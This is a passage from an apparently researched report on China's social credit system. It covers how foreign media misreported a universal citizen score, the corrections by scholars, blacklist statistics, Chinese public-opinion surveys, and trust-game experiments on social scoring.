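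Some arithmetic supports the warning about errors. Suppose that in a city of a million adults, 100 will commit a serious act of violence next year, and a model correctly flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. That 1 percent is about 10,000 people, so officials who treated a flag as proof would be wrong about more than 99 percent of the people flagged.

Lin also points out that a rating may seem to leave a person's legal rights untouched and still affect how staff treat them in health care, lending or access to government programmes. The 2025 opinions require the strongest legal basis only for penalties that reduce rights or add duties, so if a clerk handles a low-rated applicant's request more slowly and with more suspicion, the agency can say that it has imposed no penalty.

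The changes so far are modest. In 2025 the State Council published an action plan for gradually bringing AI into government services. Lin's example is a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find people on low incomes who may need help. It sorts people by need rather than trustworthiness, and the most likely serious error is missing a poor family. In IANS's account, Lin gives no example of AI deciding who loses points or goes on a blacklist.

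The more worrying proposals come from outside the social credit system. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent in which Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents". The system would base its predictions on reports of a person's personality traits, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". This is only a proposal, and the university did not specify how to collect this data. But the March 2025 ban on private information covers only credit evaluations, so it would not stop an agency from building this system under another name.

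## How the scheme was reported abroad

China has never had a single score for every citizen, calculated by AI from cameras, purchases and social media posts, but many people outside the country believe it does. Journalists, campaigners and politicians put this claim together between 2015 and 2018, mostly from real material about several separate schemes, some of which existed only as plans.

### A company's score in 2015

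*China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (Stanley, 5 October 2015) described a comprehensive "credit score" built from purchases, social networks and algorithms. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), relied on one commentator's essay and a little other reporting, and told readers that the summary was only as good as those accounts.

A month later, Tech Wire Asia's *How does China's new and terrifying credit score system work?* repeated the main points, saying that everyone's identity card would be linked to a score between 350 and 950 that measured both their ability to pay and their political compliance. Reason, an American magazine, quoted more of the ACLU's details: people could find out which friends might be hurting their scores, those with 700 points could easily get a travel permit for Singapore, and almost 100,000 people had boasted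 about their scores on China's equivalent of Twitter.

The score range, the role of friends and the travel perks all came from Sesame Credit, the optional score that Alibaba's finance affiliate had launched that January. Privacy International's *China's Ant Financial deploys credit-worthiness scores* also describes users posting their Sesame scores online almost as soon as the service opened. The ACLU's account presented this score as a political one that covered the whole population.

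The Week's *China's tyrannical new 'credit score' is a warning to America* said that Tencent and Alibaba would run the national system. The central bank had invited both companies' credit firms to prepare for a pilot, but it never gave either a licence of its own. Popular Science's *China Makes Being A Loyal Citizen Fun, With Mandatory National Game* called a voluntary score mandatory in its headline. The article also quoted the government's aims from what it called a "January directive". The quoted words come from the State Council's plan of June 2014, and the central bank announced its pilot in January 2015. Anyone who confused the two documents would naturally conclude that Sesame was carrying out the State Council's plan.

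The Conversation's *China's plan to put two-faced citizens on credit blacklist* cited a translated summary of the State Council's plan and reported that China intended to give each of its 1.3 billion citizens a score by 2020. The State Council had ordered a credit *record* for every person, which need not contain a score. The article also said that American banks were using surprisingly similar methods to judge customers who had no credit history, a comparison that has held up better.

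*How China plans to blacklist financially unstable citizens* (Morrison and Cianciolo, 2015), a commentary in Fortune, has another mistake in its title. The courts' list is for debtors who can pay but refuse, so financially unstable debtors are supposed to be left off it, although courts have sometimes listed them by mistake.

### From four policy areas to one number

MCLC's *Social credit system relies on big data*, a mailing list's copy of an October 2016 news report, describes an ambition to gather all online information about companies and citizens. The government would then score each of them on their "political, commercial, social and legal" credit. These four look very much like the plan's four policy areas: government, commerce, society and justice. But the plan's government section is about whether officials are honest, and its justice section is mainly about whether courts, prosecutors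 and police are. The reporter seems to have mistaken a list of institutions that needed to improve for a list of things to measure in each citizen.

The reporter admitted that the government had not announced how it would calculate the scores. The simplest explanation is that it had not planned a national score. The report was partly right about where policy was heading, though. Brussee points out in *China's social credit score* that two months later the State Council told officials to explore ways of managing scores for personal integrity. The Economist was less cautious that year. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, criticises its headlines "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State" and "China's Digital Dictatorship" as the most exaggerated in the major Western press.

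The best-known version of the claim appeared in October 2017. Rachel Botsman, a British writer on trust, asked readers of Wired's British edition to imagine a government that tracked what they bought, where they went and who their friends were, and turned it all into one number. Botsman wrote that taking part was voluntary then but would be compulsory by 2020. The voluntary scheme was Sesame, and 2020 was the deadline in the 2014 plan. Botsman treated Sesame as a trial for the state's own score, an idea that Creemers called speculative the following year.

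The popular claim that purchases affect a person's score also came from Sesame. A manager there said that someone who bought nappies would seem more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day. Sesame later denied that what people bought affected their scores. Its formula is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which statement was true, but neither was about a government score.

*The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Xiao, 2019) repeated Wired's phrase "big data meets Big Brother" in an academic journal and said that the social credit system would assess the conduct of everyone in the country. It also described facial recognition cameras, software that identifies voices on phone calls, and a programme of DNA collection. All of these existed, and a reader could easily have assumed that the information they gathered went into the score.

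### A television episode and a vice president

In "Nosedive", an October 2016 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, people rate one another out of five after every encounter, and the heroine can't get a seat on a plane when her rating falls. The episode is not about China, but reports on the social credit system routinely compared the two. The China Project's *Social credit system* (2018) told readers that any article they had seen on the subject had probably mentioned Orwell or *Black Mirror*.

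The comparison drew on the ban on flying, which is real. In China, though, the ban follows a court's finding about an unpaid judgment, or an offence on a plane or train, and doesn't depend on the opinions of neighbours and colleagues. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, did find one set of rules that came close to "Nosedive". According to China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018), new rules for online chat groups required the companies that run them to give users a credit level and adjust their service to match. Daum called this "very new and very dangerous". A company could restrict someone without any decision by a court or agency, and it had an incentive to be too strict, since the authorities could punish it for letting offenders stay but not for removing harmless people.

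Mike Pence, then the US vice president, brought the claim into American foreign policy on 4 October 2018 in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (Pence, 2018), he said that China's rulers aimed to introduce by 2020 "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "Social Credit Score".

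Pence also quoted an official promise to make it "hard for the discredited to take a single step". This was fair, because the 2014 plan contains almost the same threat. But it was unfair to call the system a score, which no national document does, and the claim about every facet of life ignored how much of the plan concerns commerce. The speech also covered internet censorship, the persecution of Christians and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China was already doing all of these things, and by mentioning the score alongside them, Pence made his forecast about it sound equally well established.

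### Where each part of the claim came from

| Part of the claim | Real source | What the source was |
|---|---|---|
| A three-digit number | Sesame Credit | A company's optional score |
| Every citizen, by 2020 | The 2014 plan | A deadline for records, laws and data sharing |
| Points for daily behaviour | About 20 cities, and some counties and villages | Local schemes, each with its own rules |
| No flights for low scorers | Mainly the courts' list | A penalty for defying a judgment, with no score involved |
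| Cameras | Police systems and a few local trials | Mostly separate from social credit |
| Social media posts | The plan's blacklist for internet users | An order that agencies largely ignored |
| AI | Official talk of big data | Mostly an aspiration, while staff worked from records |

Most mistakes in these reports were of four kinds. Writers described plans as if they were already in effect, attributed a company's score to the state, presented one town's rules as the whole country's, or mistook a list for a score.

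Brussee, who collected statements from European parliamentary debates and online comments, quotes one that presents local rules as national: "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education." This is probably a garbled version of Rongcheng's 2016 rules, under which a resident who fell to 950 points got a B and an "education" that consisted of a talking-to. The word "re-education" suggests the camps in Xinjiang. On Sesame's scale, 950 is the highest possible score.

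In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Vincent Brussee* (2023), Brussee compares the spread of the claim to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. He says a few analysts read a vague policy document as a plan for repression and combined it with odd local experiments, some of which were only ideas. He says others, including some well-known China experts, repeated the result because it fitted what they already believed about surveillance in China.

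Even MERICS, later a leading source of corrections, used similar language at first. An early MERICS report by Meissner described a scheme to "monitor, rate, and regulate" citizens and companies, with big data technology as the key. But Meissner recognised that the scheme's main purpose was to steer businesses, which much of the press missed.

### The corrections

Daum, Creemers and MERICS all started from Chinese laws and policy documents. In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), Daum divides social credit into financial credit reporting, regulators' blacklists and moral education, and finds no overall evaluation of people in any of them. The central bank's credit report, for example, lists a person's debts and obligations, and lenders draw their own conclusions. Shanghai did have an app that scored residents, but Daum called it "a publicity stunt at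 worst". Using it was voluntary and had no consequences, and the city's social credit regulation did not mention it.

Creemers explained in May 2018 that a person was either on a blacklist or not. Some local trials used facial recognition cameras, but most of the data came from digitised government records. Creemers could document only one automatic function, which flagged for closer scrutiny anyone who appeared three or more times on agencies' lists.

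MERICS found in 2021 that social credit was the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring programmes. Some of the ideas that had most alarmed foreign reporters had already failed. Suzhou never carried out its plan to work with gaming platforms to penalise video gamers, and Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and parking fees out of its scores.

Daum and Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, made a related criticism in Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!'*. They argued that Western media wrongly assumed the system was mainly about individuals, used surveillance data and ran on the latest technology. They said the rules specify ordinary spreadsheets.

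### How many people the system penalises

MERICS estimated how many people, companies and government bodies went onto blacklists each year from 2018 to 2020. Brussee's book on social credit gives figures for penalties as of 2023.

| Group | Blacklisted each year, 2018 to 2020 | Penalised each year, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.15 to 0.3 percent | About 0.3 percent |
| Companies | 1 to 2 percent | About 1 percent |
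| Government bodies | Below 0.1 percent | No figure |

In the 28 cities the government had chosen as models, just over 700,000 people and companies were on blacklists, equal to 0.5 percent of the population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings were for defying court judgments. These figures contradict the idea that the state is constantly rewarding and punishing everyone, and they support the claim that companies are the main target. Another MERICS count also supports that claim. Companies made up 73 percent of the mentions of target groups in official documents, and individuals 10 percent. Some later accounts wrongly present the last two figures as shares of penalties.

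But 0.3 percent of 1.4 billion people is about 4.2 million a year. Over ten years that could be up to 42 million people, although the real number must be lower because people often appear more than once. The annual share also leaves out debtors' families and people who change their behaviour to stay off a list. MERICS considers this deterrence one of the system's main purposes, which is why state media publicise the punishments so widely. In a Chinese newspaper's survey, 84 percent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

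### Where the corrections went too far

The critics had good reasons for alarm. The State Council asked for records on everyone and grades for internet users, and officials promised that anyone untrustworthy in one area would face restrictions everywhere. But reporters were wrong to describe this vague and threatening plan as a finished system. They could not easily have checked what it meant in practice, because Chinese officials did not know either. Brussee says that if you asked a hundred officials what the system was, half would have no idea and the others would all give different answers.

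Some corrections were also wrong. In the November 2018 interview, Daum said that a bad score had no consequences in any of the local schemes. But under Rongcheng's rules at the time, residents with a C or D lost welfare benefits and had trouble getting loans and public jobs. Six months before the interview, Creemers had mentioned Rongcheng's ban on government jobs and contracts. Daum later said, more carefully, that such penalties were minor compared with the legal punishments for the same acts. This is reasonable for a drunk driver, who may face a criminal conviction, but less so for someone who has broken no law.

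Daum and MERICS both described social credit as a way to enforce existing obligations, but about a third of the offences in Meritown's 2019 rules were not illegal.

The fact that social credit enforces the law is not always reassuring. MERICS notes that the law includes censorship rules and that officials sometimes go beyond it. In Inner Mongolia in 2020, the authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school in protest at compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Creemers was right that social credit is not mainly a political tool, but local officials could still use it for political purposes.

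Brussee also argues that Chinese leaders would not want a universal score. He says that a number made by adding up unrelated conduct is no use to anyone, and that openly watching the whole population could provoke resistance when the police already have covert ways to deal with dissidents. The second argument is stronger, because officials have built scores even when they weren't useful. Rongcheng combined traffic tickets with volunteering, and Brussee himself points out that Alibaba had the highest possible score in Zhejiang while regulators were investigating it for monopolistic behaviour.

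### The "data state"

The most serious academic reply to the corrections does not depend on there being a score. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Anne Cheung and Yongxi Chen, legal scholars at the University of Hong Kong, argue that social credit could turn China into a "data state" if its parts were fully joined together and connected to the government's other data projects. They define a data state as one that can comprehensively monitor, evaluate and control people through data, leaving them little room to defend their autonomy.

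They distinguish a person's "bio-self", the human being, from the "data self", the identity that a system builds from records about that person. Suppose Zhou, the workshop owner on the courts' list, has paid his debt but a clerk has failed to record the payment. His bio-self owes nothing, but his data self is still a defaulter, so the railway refuses to sell him a ticket. The data self dominates when institutions act on the record and the person has no good way to correct it.

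This danger grows as more institutions act on the same record. In January 2016, 44 bodies, including four agencies of the Communist Party's Central Committee, agreed to jointly punish people on the courts' list. National policy documents never defined "credit", so the state decided what counted as trustworthy, recorded whether people met its standard, and punished those who did not. By the end of 2020, only nine provincial-level legislatures had passed regulations to govern these practices.

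Cheung and Chen's claim that the system's institutional and technical targets appeared to have been met by 2020 is less well supported. MERICS found at about the same time that most blacklist records were still not reaching the central databases. Cheung and Chen also deliberately left out companies and the government's own trustworthiness, so they saw a system aimed at citizens, while MERICS studied the whole system and saw that it was aimed mostly at companies.

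MERICS accepts that the Chinese state is gaining power over data, but finds most of that power in police programmes such as Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. These are far more invasive than social credit, more secretive and less limited by law. By 2021 cameras covered almost the whole country, and the police were testing AI to analyse the data collected. Xiao's main mistake was therefore about social credit's role in the surveillance, since the cameras were real.

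The difference matters for people in China, because a campaign against an imaginary score does not help someone the police are watching. Daum adds that a caricature of China makes people elsewhere less careful, since anything milder than total control by algorithm starts to seem acceptable. Brussee's example is a Dutch blacklist for tax fraud that wrongly targeted tens of thousands of people without using a citizen score.

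### From 2024 to the RedNote question

Table.Media's *Corporate social credit system affects more and more companies* (2024) reports that the international media had lost interest in social credit by January 2024, even though the limited data available suggested a significant rise in the number of blacklisted companies in 2023. An August 2024 report by GHRD, a human rights group, still repeated the old claim that individuals receive scores for their finances, legal compliance and social conduct, and face penalties if the scores are low. The NDRC had ruled out such penalties five years earlier.

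In early 2025 many Americans joined RedNote, a Chinese social media app, where they could question Chinese people directly. According to Beijing Review's *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, one of their most common questions was whether China tracks citizens' behaviour and gives them a "social credit score" that affects what services they can use or what they can buy. The state-run magazine answered "yes" in June 2025.

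The article's explanation supports only part of that answer. It describes a system that collects and publishes data on whether people, businesses and government bodies comply with the law, and does not mention a national score. But it also mentions deductions from "credit scores" for misconduct such as traffic violations, without saying that only some local schemes do this, and presents Sesame as a complement to the official system. An American reader could have come away with much the same picture as in 2015, this time from a Chinese government source. A more accurate answer would have been that the state keeps records on everyone and punishes some people severely because of them, but does not give everyone a score.

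## Public approval, and whether scoring makes people trust each other

Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin conducted the first survey of Chinese internet users' views on social credit in early 2018 and published it in 2019. The 2,209 respondents were between 14 and 65 and matched the country's internet users in age, gender and region. Kostka's summary for MERICS, *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, reports that 80 percent approved of social credit somewhat or strongly, 19 percent neither approved nor disapproved, and 1 percent disapproved. The researchers also interviewed 15 people, who were just as positive.

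It is harder to tell what these people approved of. More than 80 percent used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, but only 7 percent said they were part of a local government pilot. Although 43 percent lived in one of the 42 places with a pilot, only 11 percent of those residents knew it. Those who knew made up less than 5 percent of the whole sample, so about a third of the people who said they were in a pilot apparently lived somewhere without one. Most respondents must have been judging Sesame or the general idea of social credit.

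Approval was strongest among older people and among the wealthy, the educated and city dwellers. Kostka found this surprising, because research by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu suggests that young, educated people in China's coastal cities lean liberal, and one might expect liberals to dislike being rated. Kostka prefers the explanation that wealthy, educated and urban people benefit more from the scores, since deposit-free rentals and faster hotel check-ins are worth most to people who rent cars and stay in hotels. Another possibility is that they like new technology.

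Respondents also hoped that social credit would make other people behave better. FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* reports that three-quarters told Kostka that Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit was a good way to tackle it. 72 percent said a company's social credit assessment influenced what they bought. Many respondents thus seem to have pictured themselves using scores, for example to choose a safe restaurant, more than being scored.

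MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) is based on a survey of students at three universities. Few of them worried about surveillance, mainly because they assumed that the security services could already get any data they wanted, which is closer to resignation than approval. The paper cautions against the common assumption that Chinese people care less about privacy than Westerners do.

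The interviewees worried more about fairness. Some suspected that "people in powerful positions" would not have to meet the same standards, and one pointed out how hard it would be to repair a score after a long illness. In the survey, people who believed that the companies calculated their scores fairly and openly were more likely to approve. Sesame keeps its formula secret, so its users could not check whether their scores were calculated fairly.

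### Support for particular punishments

Chuncheng Liu, one of the two sociologists who studied Meritown, surveyed 1,173 urban adults in more detail about the state's schemes from January to April 2020. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises the results.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| **Monitor** misbehaviour on trains | 75% |
| Monitor people who spread rumours online | 74% |
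| Monitor domestic violence | 71% |
| Monitor how people sort their rubbish | 59% |
| Monitor protests and petitions | 49% |
| **Punish** a poor record with a ban on civil service jobs | 78% |
| Punish it with travel restrictions | 77% |
| Punish it by limiting promotion at work | 68% |
| Punish it by limiting internet use | 48% |
| Punish it by informing the neighbours | 47% |
| Punish it by keeping the person's child out of private schools | 42% |

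Support fell when a punishment affected a person's home and family. Most respondents would have backed the courts' travel ban on people who fail to comply with judgments, but not the ban on sending their children to expensive private schools. Supporters mostly said that unruly people needed discipline or that the law had gaps. Opponents mostly complained of unclear rules and lost freedom.

Party members and people with relatives in government jobs were less supportive than others. The researchers suggest that the state scrutinizes them more closely and that they have too little power to avoid it. This fits the evidence from Meritown, where government employees got the closest attention.

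Liu found that people who had used Sesame or Tencent's score tended not to support either the monitoring or the punishments. Liu asked about the state's schemes, whereas Kostka, whose results seem to contradict Liu's, asked about social credit in general, including the commercial scores. Someone can enjoy renting a bicycle without a deposit and still not want the government to limit their promotion.

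### Telling people about repression

People may also approve of social credit because they know little about its political uses. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. In 2019, they randomly divided 750 students at three elite universities into four groups. One group got no extra information. Another learned how social credit keeps order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. A third learned how it can serve repression, for example by punishing someone who criticised the government. The last group learned about both.

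SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* reports that average support among students was about 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression reduced it by 12 percent, which would bring it to about 6.6. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Learning about public order made no difference, presumably because the students already knew about it.

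The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from the three most important state media outlets. Only about 18 (2.8 percent) were negative, and just one sentence in one of them concerned political repression. Yet at least ten local governments had written punishments for petitioners or protesters into their rules. Xu and colleagues argue that people rarely notice digital repression because it has few targets, and that propaganda and censorship hide it further. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, also describes digital control as largely hidden from the public.

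The experiment shows that ignorance raises support, but the effect is fairly small. Students who had just learned that the system could punish critics of the government still rated it well above 5 out of 10. One short message may not offset years of favourable news, so fuller information could have a larger effect. The students may also have thought that an orderly society was worth the risk, particularly if they did not expect to criticise the government themselves. Elite students are an unusual group, so the experiment does not show how other Chinese people would respond.

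Support also depends on what kind of behaviour the system records. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) showed 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of the system. The Western account lowered support when it concerned monitoring of social behaviour, but not when it concerned financial behaviour. These respondents apparently made the distinction Chinese lawyers had asked for, between recording debts and recording how people live.

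### Can people answer freely?

All of these surveys asked people in a one-party state for their opinion of a government policy. Researchers can check whether fear affects the answers with a *list experiment*, which lets people give a sensitive answer without revealing it. Suppose one group sees three harmless statements, and its members agree with 1.5 of them on average. A second group sees the same three plus "I support the Communist Party", and its members agree with 2.1 on average. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 60 percent of the second group support the Party. Each person reports only a number, so the interviewer can't tell which people support it.

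*Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys* compares direct questions with list experiments in China. More than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly. The list experiments put support between 50 and 70 percent, and the researchers regard even that as an upper limit. They advise scholars to stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

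If fear inflated answers about social credit by the same 20 to 40 points, true approval would be between 40 and 60 percent, rather than the 80 percent Kostka found. The true figure is probably higher, because it is safer to criticise a scheme for renting bicycles than the Party. Kostka argues that support must be fairly strong because half of the respondents approved strongly. This is weaker evidence, since a frightened person might also choose the most enthusiastic answer.

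Liu's results are more convincing. Respondents who were afraid should have been especially careful to say they supported monitoring protesters, yet this got the least support of any kind of monitoring. In *Disguised Repression*, a study of how the state punishes its critics, Pan, Xu and Xu (2026) reminded a random half of their respondents that their answers were anonymous. The reminder did not change the answers, which suggests that people were not hiding their views, although someone who distrusts a survey may also distrust its promise of anonymity. A list experiment about social credit itself would be a better test.

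People can also like such a system without pressure from the state. Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik (2024), in *State surveillance in the digital age*, asked 147 Facebook and Instagram users in Slovenia about a similar register. Those who thought it would be useful, for example against crime, had a better opinion of it. The sample was small and the participants had volunteered, so the survey can't show how many Slovenians would approve. But the participants' reasons resemble those Chinese respondents gave.

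In the Chinese survey of 2,028 internet users that SCCEI describes, people who trusted others less supported social credit more, because they believed it would make society more trustworthy. Officials have encouraged this hope. The University of Vienna's *Protecting society from itself* (2026) summarises a study of Chinese social media by H. Christoph Steinhardt and Christian Göbel, which found that the state had some success in presenting its deeper reach into society as protection against a lack of social norms. Steinhardt's earlier work with Delhey and Gong, however, had found no collapse of trust.

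### Why strangers need records

The best argument for social credit starts with the harm distrust does. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Knight quotes, wrote that without trust people could manage only very simple cooperation that they could complete on the spot. They could buy apples with cash at a market, but not pay a builder in advance or lend to a stranger.

People have long used records to get around this. Knight mentions the reputation networks of medieval merchants who traded between Europe and North Africa, the ledgers and credit ratings that helped British and American markets grow, and the ratings on today's shopping sites. In an article on the ethics of social credit, Clancy places China's system in this tradition. Clancy argues that all societies struggle to get large numbers of people to cooperate, that China's system is a response to this problem, and that critics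 who condemn the system wholesale ignore how serious the problem is in China.

Suppose half the decorators in a town are honest and finish every job. The other half are selfish and do whatever pays best. A customer has to pay 100 in advance for work worth 150 to her. If she can't tell the decorators apart and the selfish ones run off with the money, hiring one is worth only 75 to her on average. She therefore hires nobody, and the honest decorators lose business because of the selfish ones.

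The town now introduces a fine of 100 for leaving a job unfinished, and catches half of those who do. A selfish decorator would save work worth 40 to him by not finishing, but his expected fine is 50, so he finishes the job. The customer can hire anyone and come out 50 ahead, and the honest decorators get their business back. This would be a large improvement for the problems of unpaid bills and bad food described in the 2014 plan.

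### Why good behaviour stops being evidence

But the customer still doesn't know whether her decorator is honest. An honest man and a selfish man would both have finished the job, so the finished job tells her nothing about which one she hired. The chance that a decorator is honest, given that he has finished a job, is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *b*)

where *h* is the share of honest decorators in the town and *b* the chance that a selfish one finishes the job. Without a penalty, *b* is 0, and one finished job proves that a decorator is honest. With the penalty, *b* is 1, and the chance that he is honest stays at one half however many jobs he finishes. If the penalty deterred only half of the selfish decorators, a finished job would raise the chance to two-thirds.

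The customer has what the Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called assurance, which lasts only as long as the penalty for cheating outweighs the gain. If decorators can gain 60 from a bigger job, or if the town cuts its inspectors and catches only three cheats in ten, a selfish decorator will leave while an honest one stays, and the customer won't know which kind she hired until it is too late.

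A blacklist can help a stranger judge whom to trust even when penalties are heavy. A decorator who abandons a job despite the penalty is not honest, unless he fell ill or the town made a mistake. But a clean record becomes weaker evidence of honesty as penalties rise, because dishonest people also behave well to avoid them. This is a problem for a scheme that rewards good records as signs of character.

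Credit files and seller ratings have the same limit, which is that they can make people reliable without making them honest. An online seller with 5,000 good reviews has a strong reason to send the next parcel even if he is dishonest, because a bad review would lose him sales. Buyers don't usually mind, as long as the parcel arrives. Supporters of social credit can fairly say that most of commerce works this way and that the government was right to want more of it. But that is a case for better enforcement, and the State Council had also promised a rise in honesty.

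Assurance might still lead to trust. Once the customer dares to hire strangers, she may have many good experiences and come to trust people more, even if nobody has become more trustworthy. The selfish decorators may also get used to finishing their jobs, and this change in character, or at least in habit, would last after the penalty ended.

Yamagishi's research gives a reason to expect the opposite. In a 1994 study, he and Midori Yamagishi found that Americans expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, although Japan was known for its close and lasting relationships. They argued that people in such relationships have assurance and so don't need to learn how to judge strangers, while people who often deal with strangers get more practice. If they are right, residents who always look up a score could become worse at judging people themselves, and more helpless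 when there is no score.

### Trusting whoever keeps the score

A customer who relies on a decorator's score no longer has to trust him, but she has to trust the office that scored him. She needs its clerks to enter his record correctly, refuse his bribes and count the things she cares about. If the city scores the clerks too, she has to trust whoever scores them, and so on until she has to rely on someone who has no score.

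Luhmann distinguished trust in a person from trust in a system, such as trust that money will keep its value. Moving trust from people to a system can save a lot of effort. In a town of 100,000 adults, any of nearly 5 billion possible pairs might one day need to do business. If everyone relies on one scoring office, each resident has to judge only the office. But a resident who misjudges a decorator loses one payment, while a corrupt or careless office can harm all 100,000 residents at once.

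The last scorer in the chain can safely go unscored if it has something to lose or if others can check its work. But residents can't switch to a rival scoring office the way a lender can leave a bad credit bureau for another. The national system also exempts the Communist Party's own organisations, so the bodies at the top of the chain have no record.

Theodore Porter, an American historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders doubt their judgement. Unlike a strong profession, a weak one cannot simply ask people to rely on its expertise, so it has to show that anyone following the same rules would have got the same answer. When journalists attacked Suining's scheme, the head of its credit office defended the scores as "scientifically calculated". Porter's argument would predict this defence from an official whom the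 public did not trust.

A score can be calculated correctly from penalties that are a matter of opinion. Suining county decided to deduct 35 points for having a second child, the same as for selling counterfeits. A clerk could then apply that penalty to every resident without bias. Residents could check the clerk's addition, but they had no comparable way to check whether the 35 points were fair.

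The surveys suggest that some Chinese people want to rely on the state rather than on their neighbours. In Liu's survey, people who trusted the central government and the political system were more likely to support social credit. In the survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had little trust in others were also more likely to support it. These may be different people, since the surveys were separate. But someone who trusts the government and distrusts strangers has good reason to want the government to vouch for strangers. The scheme could work as this person hopes without making anyone trust their neighbours more.

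### Experiments with social scores

Economists measure trust with the *trust game*. One player receives some money and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags used this game to build a small social scoring system in Munich in 2022. They put 156 people, mostly students, into groups of four, and analysed the 148 who passed an attention check. In each round, the computer split each group into random pairs and gave every player 10 units. The second player received double whatever the first player sent. After each round there was a 95 percent chance of another, so players could expect about 20 rounds but never knew which would be the last.

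Second players were scored on whether they returned enough to leave both players with equal amounts. Everyone started with 1,000 points and a grade of A. A second player who received 20 units could equalize the amounts by returning 15, and lost 38 points for returning nothing. Players who lost enough points fell towards an E. First players could look up their partner's grade before deciding how much to send.

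Some groups had an open score, which let players see their own points and the limits for each grade. Others had a secret score, so players knew their grade but not their points. The remaining groups had no scores, and players who behaved unfairly got only a message reminding them to treat others fairly.

| | Reminders only | Secret score | Open score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
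| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Average gap in earnings per round within a group | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

The State Council's plan relied on both records and moral education, and this experiment roughly compares the two. The open score did better than the reminders on every measure. The secret score, like Sesame's in its secrecy, made second players return more, but first players sent no more than with reminders alone. Players with the open score also thought the system was fairer and more legitimate.

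People with low grades fared worse under the open score. After adjusting for players' earlier experiences and personal characteristics, Loefflad and colleagues found that first players sent a partner with a C about 6.7 units less than a partner with an A. With the secret score, the difference was about 3.5. Players who knew what a grade meant apparently felt more confident about punishing a bad one. A player with a C would receive almost nothing and have little chance to show that he had changed.

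Under the game's rules, players earn an average of 10 units a round plus half of what first players send. That comes to about 14 units with the open score and 13.2 without it. Loefflad and colleagues give 14.95 for the open score, which is probably a misprint, since players could earn that much only if nearly everyone sent everything. The gain by this calculation is about 6 percent, which is still worthwhile. But players in the same group influence one another, so the experiment is better treated as 39 small groups than as 148 separate people.

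The experiment can't show whether the open score created trust or assurance. A first player might have sent more because she thought better of her partner, or because she knew he would lose points if he kept the money. Players with scores reported more trust in one another than players without, but either reason could explain that too. Researchers could separate the two reasons by removing the scores after ten rounds. Players should keep sending nearly as much if they had come to trust one another, but the amounts should fall at once if they had only relied on the penalty.

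*The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (2019) reports another trust game played in small groups. Showing players their partner's trust score improved cooperation as much as showing them who the partner was. A score can therefore partly replace recognising a person, which is useful in a city, where nobody can recognise everyone.

### When the score is wrong

Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, reached the opposite conclusion after running three experiments. Participants answered questions about their education, finances and moral behaviour, then received a grade of A, B or C. They believed the grade reflected their answers, but Genevsky had assigned it at random.

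In the first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online played a game in groups of four. Each player could put money into a shared pot, which the experimenter tripled and divided equally. Players contributed less when they could see everyone's grades, and those with an A cut their contributions the most. They gave especially little when their partners had low grades.

The second experiment was a trust game with 773 students, who had ten credits to send. They sent 0.17 fewer credits on average when they could see grades. Players who received money also returned less to a partner with a low grade than to one with a high grade who had sent the same amount. They did not need to guess whether the partner would treat them well, because the partner had already sent them money.

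In the third, 557 students rated players whose grades and past contributions they could see. Generous players got better ratings than mean ones, but generosity raised ratings less for players with a C than for those with an A. The students also rated low scorers as less warm and less competent. People may react similarly outside the laboratory. In the Chinese survey of internet users, 62 percent said they would look at a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them.

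The average fall in trust is the weakest of these results, at less than 2 percent of what the students could send. The round without grades always came first, so the order of the rounds may explain some of the fall. Students also met equal numbers of partners with an A, a B and a C, whereas most of Rongcheng's residents had an A. Because students sent more to partners with higher grades, the average might have risen if most partners had an A. The unfair treatment of low scorers is better supported, because it appeared in all three experiments.

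The Munich and Rotterdam results are compatible because the Munich grades were accurate and Genevsky's were meaningless. In Munich, a computer recorded without error everything people did as second players, and others used the resulting score only to decide how much to send to second players. Players could protect their grades by behaving well, while Genevsky's participants kept the same grade whatever they did. People in both studies took the grades seriously, which helped them when the score was accurate but led them to mistreat people who had done nothing wrong when it was meaningless.

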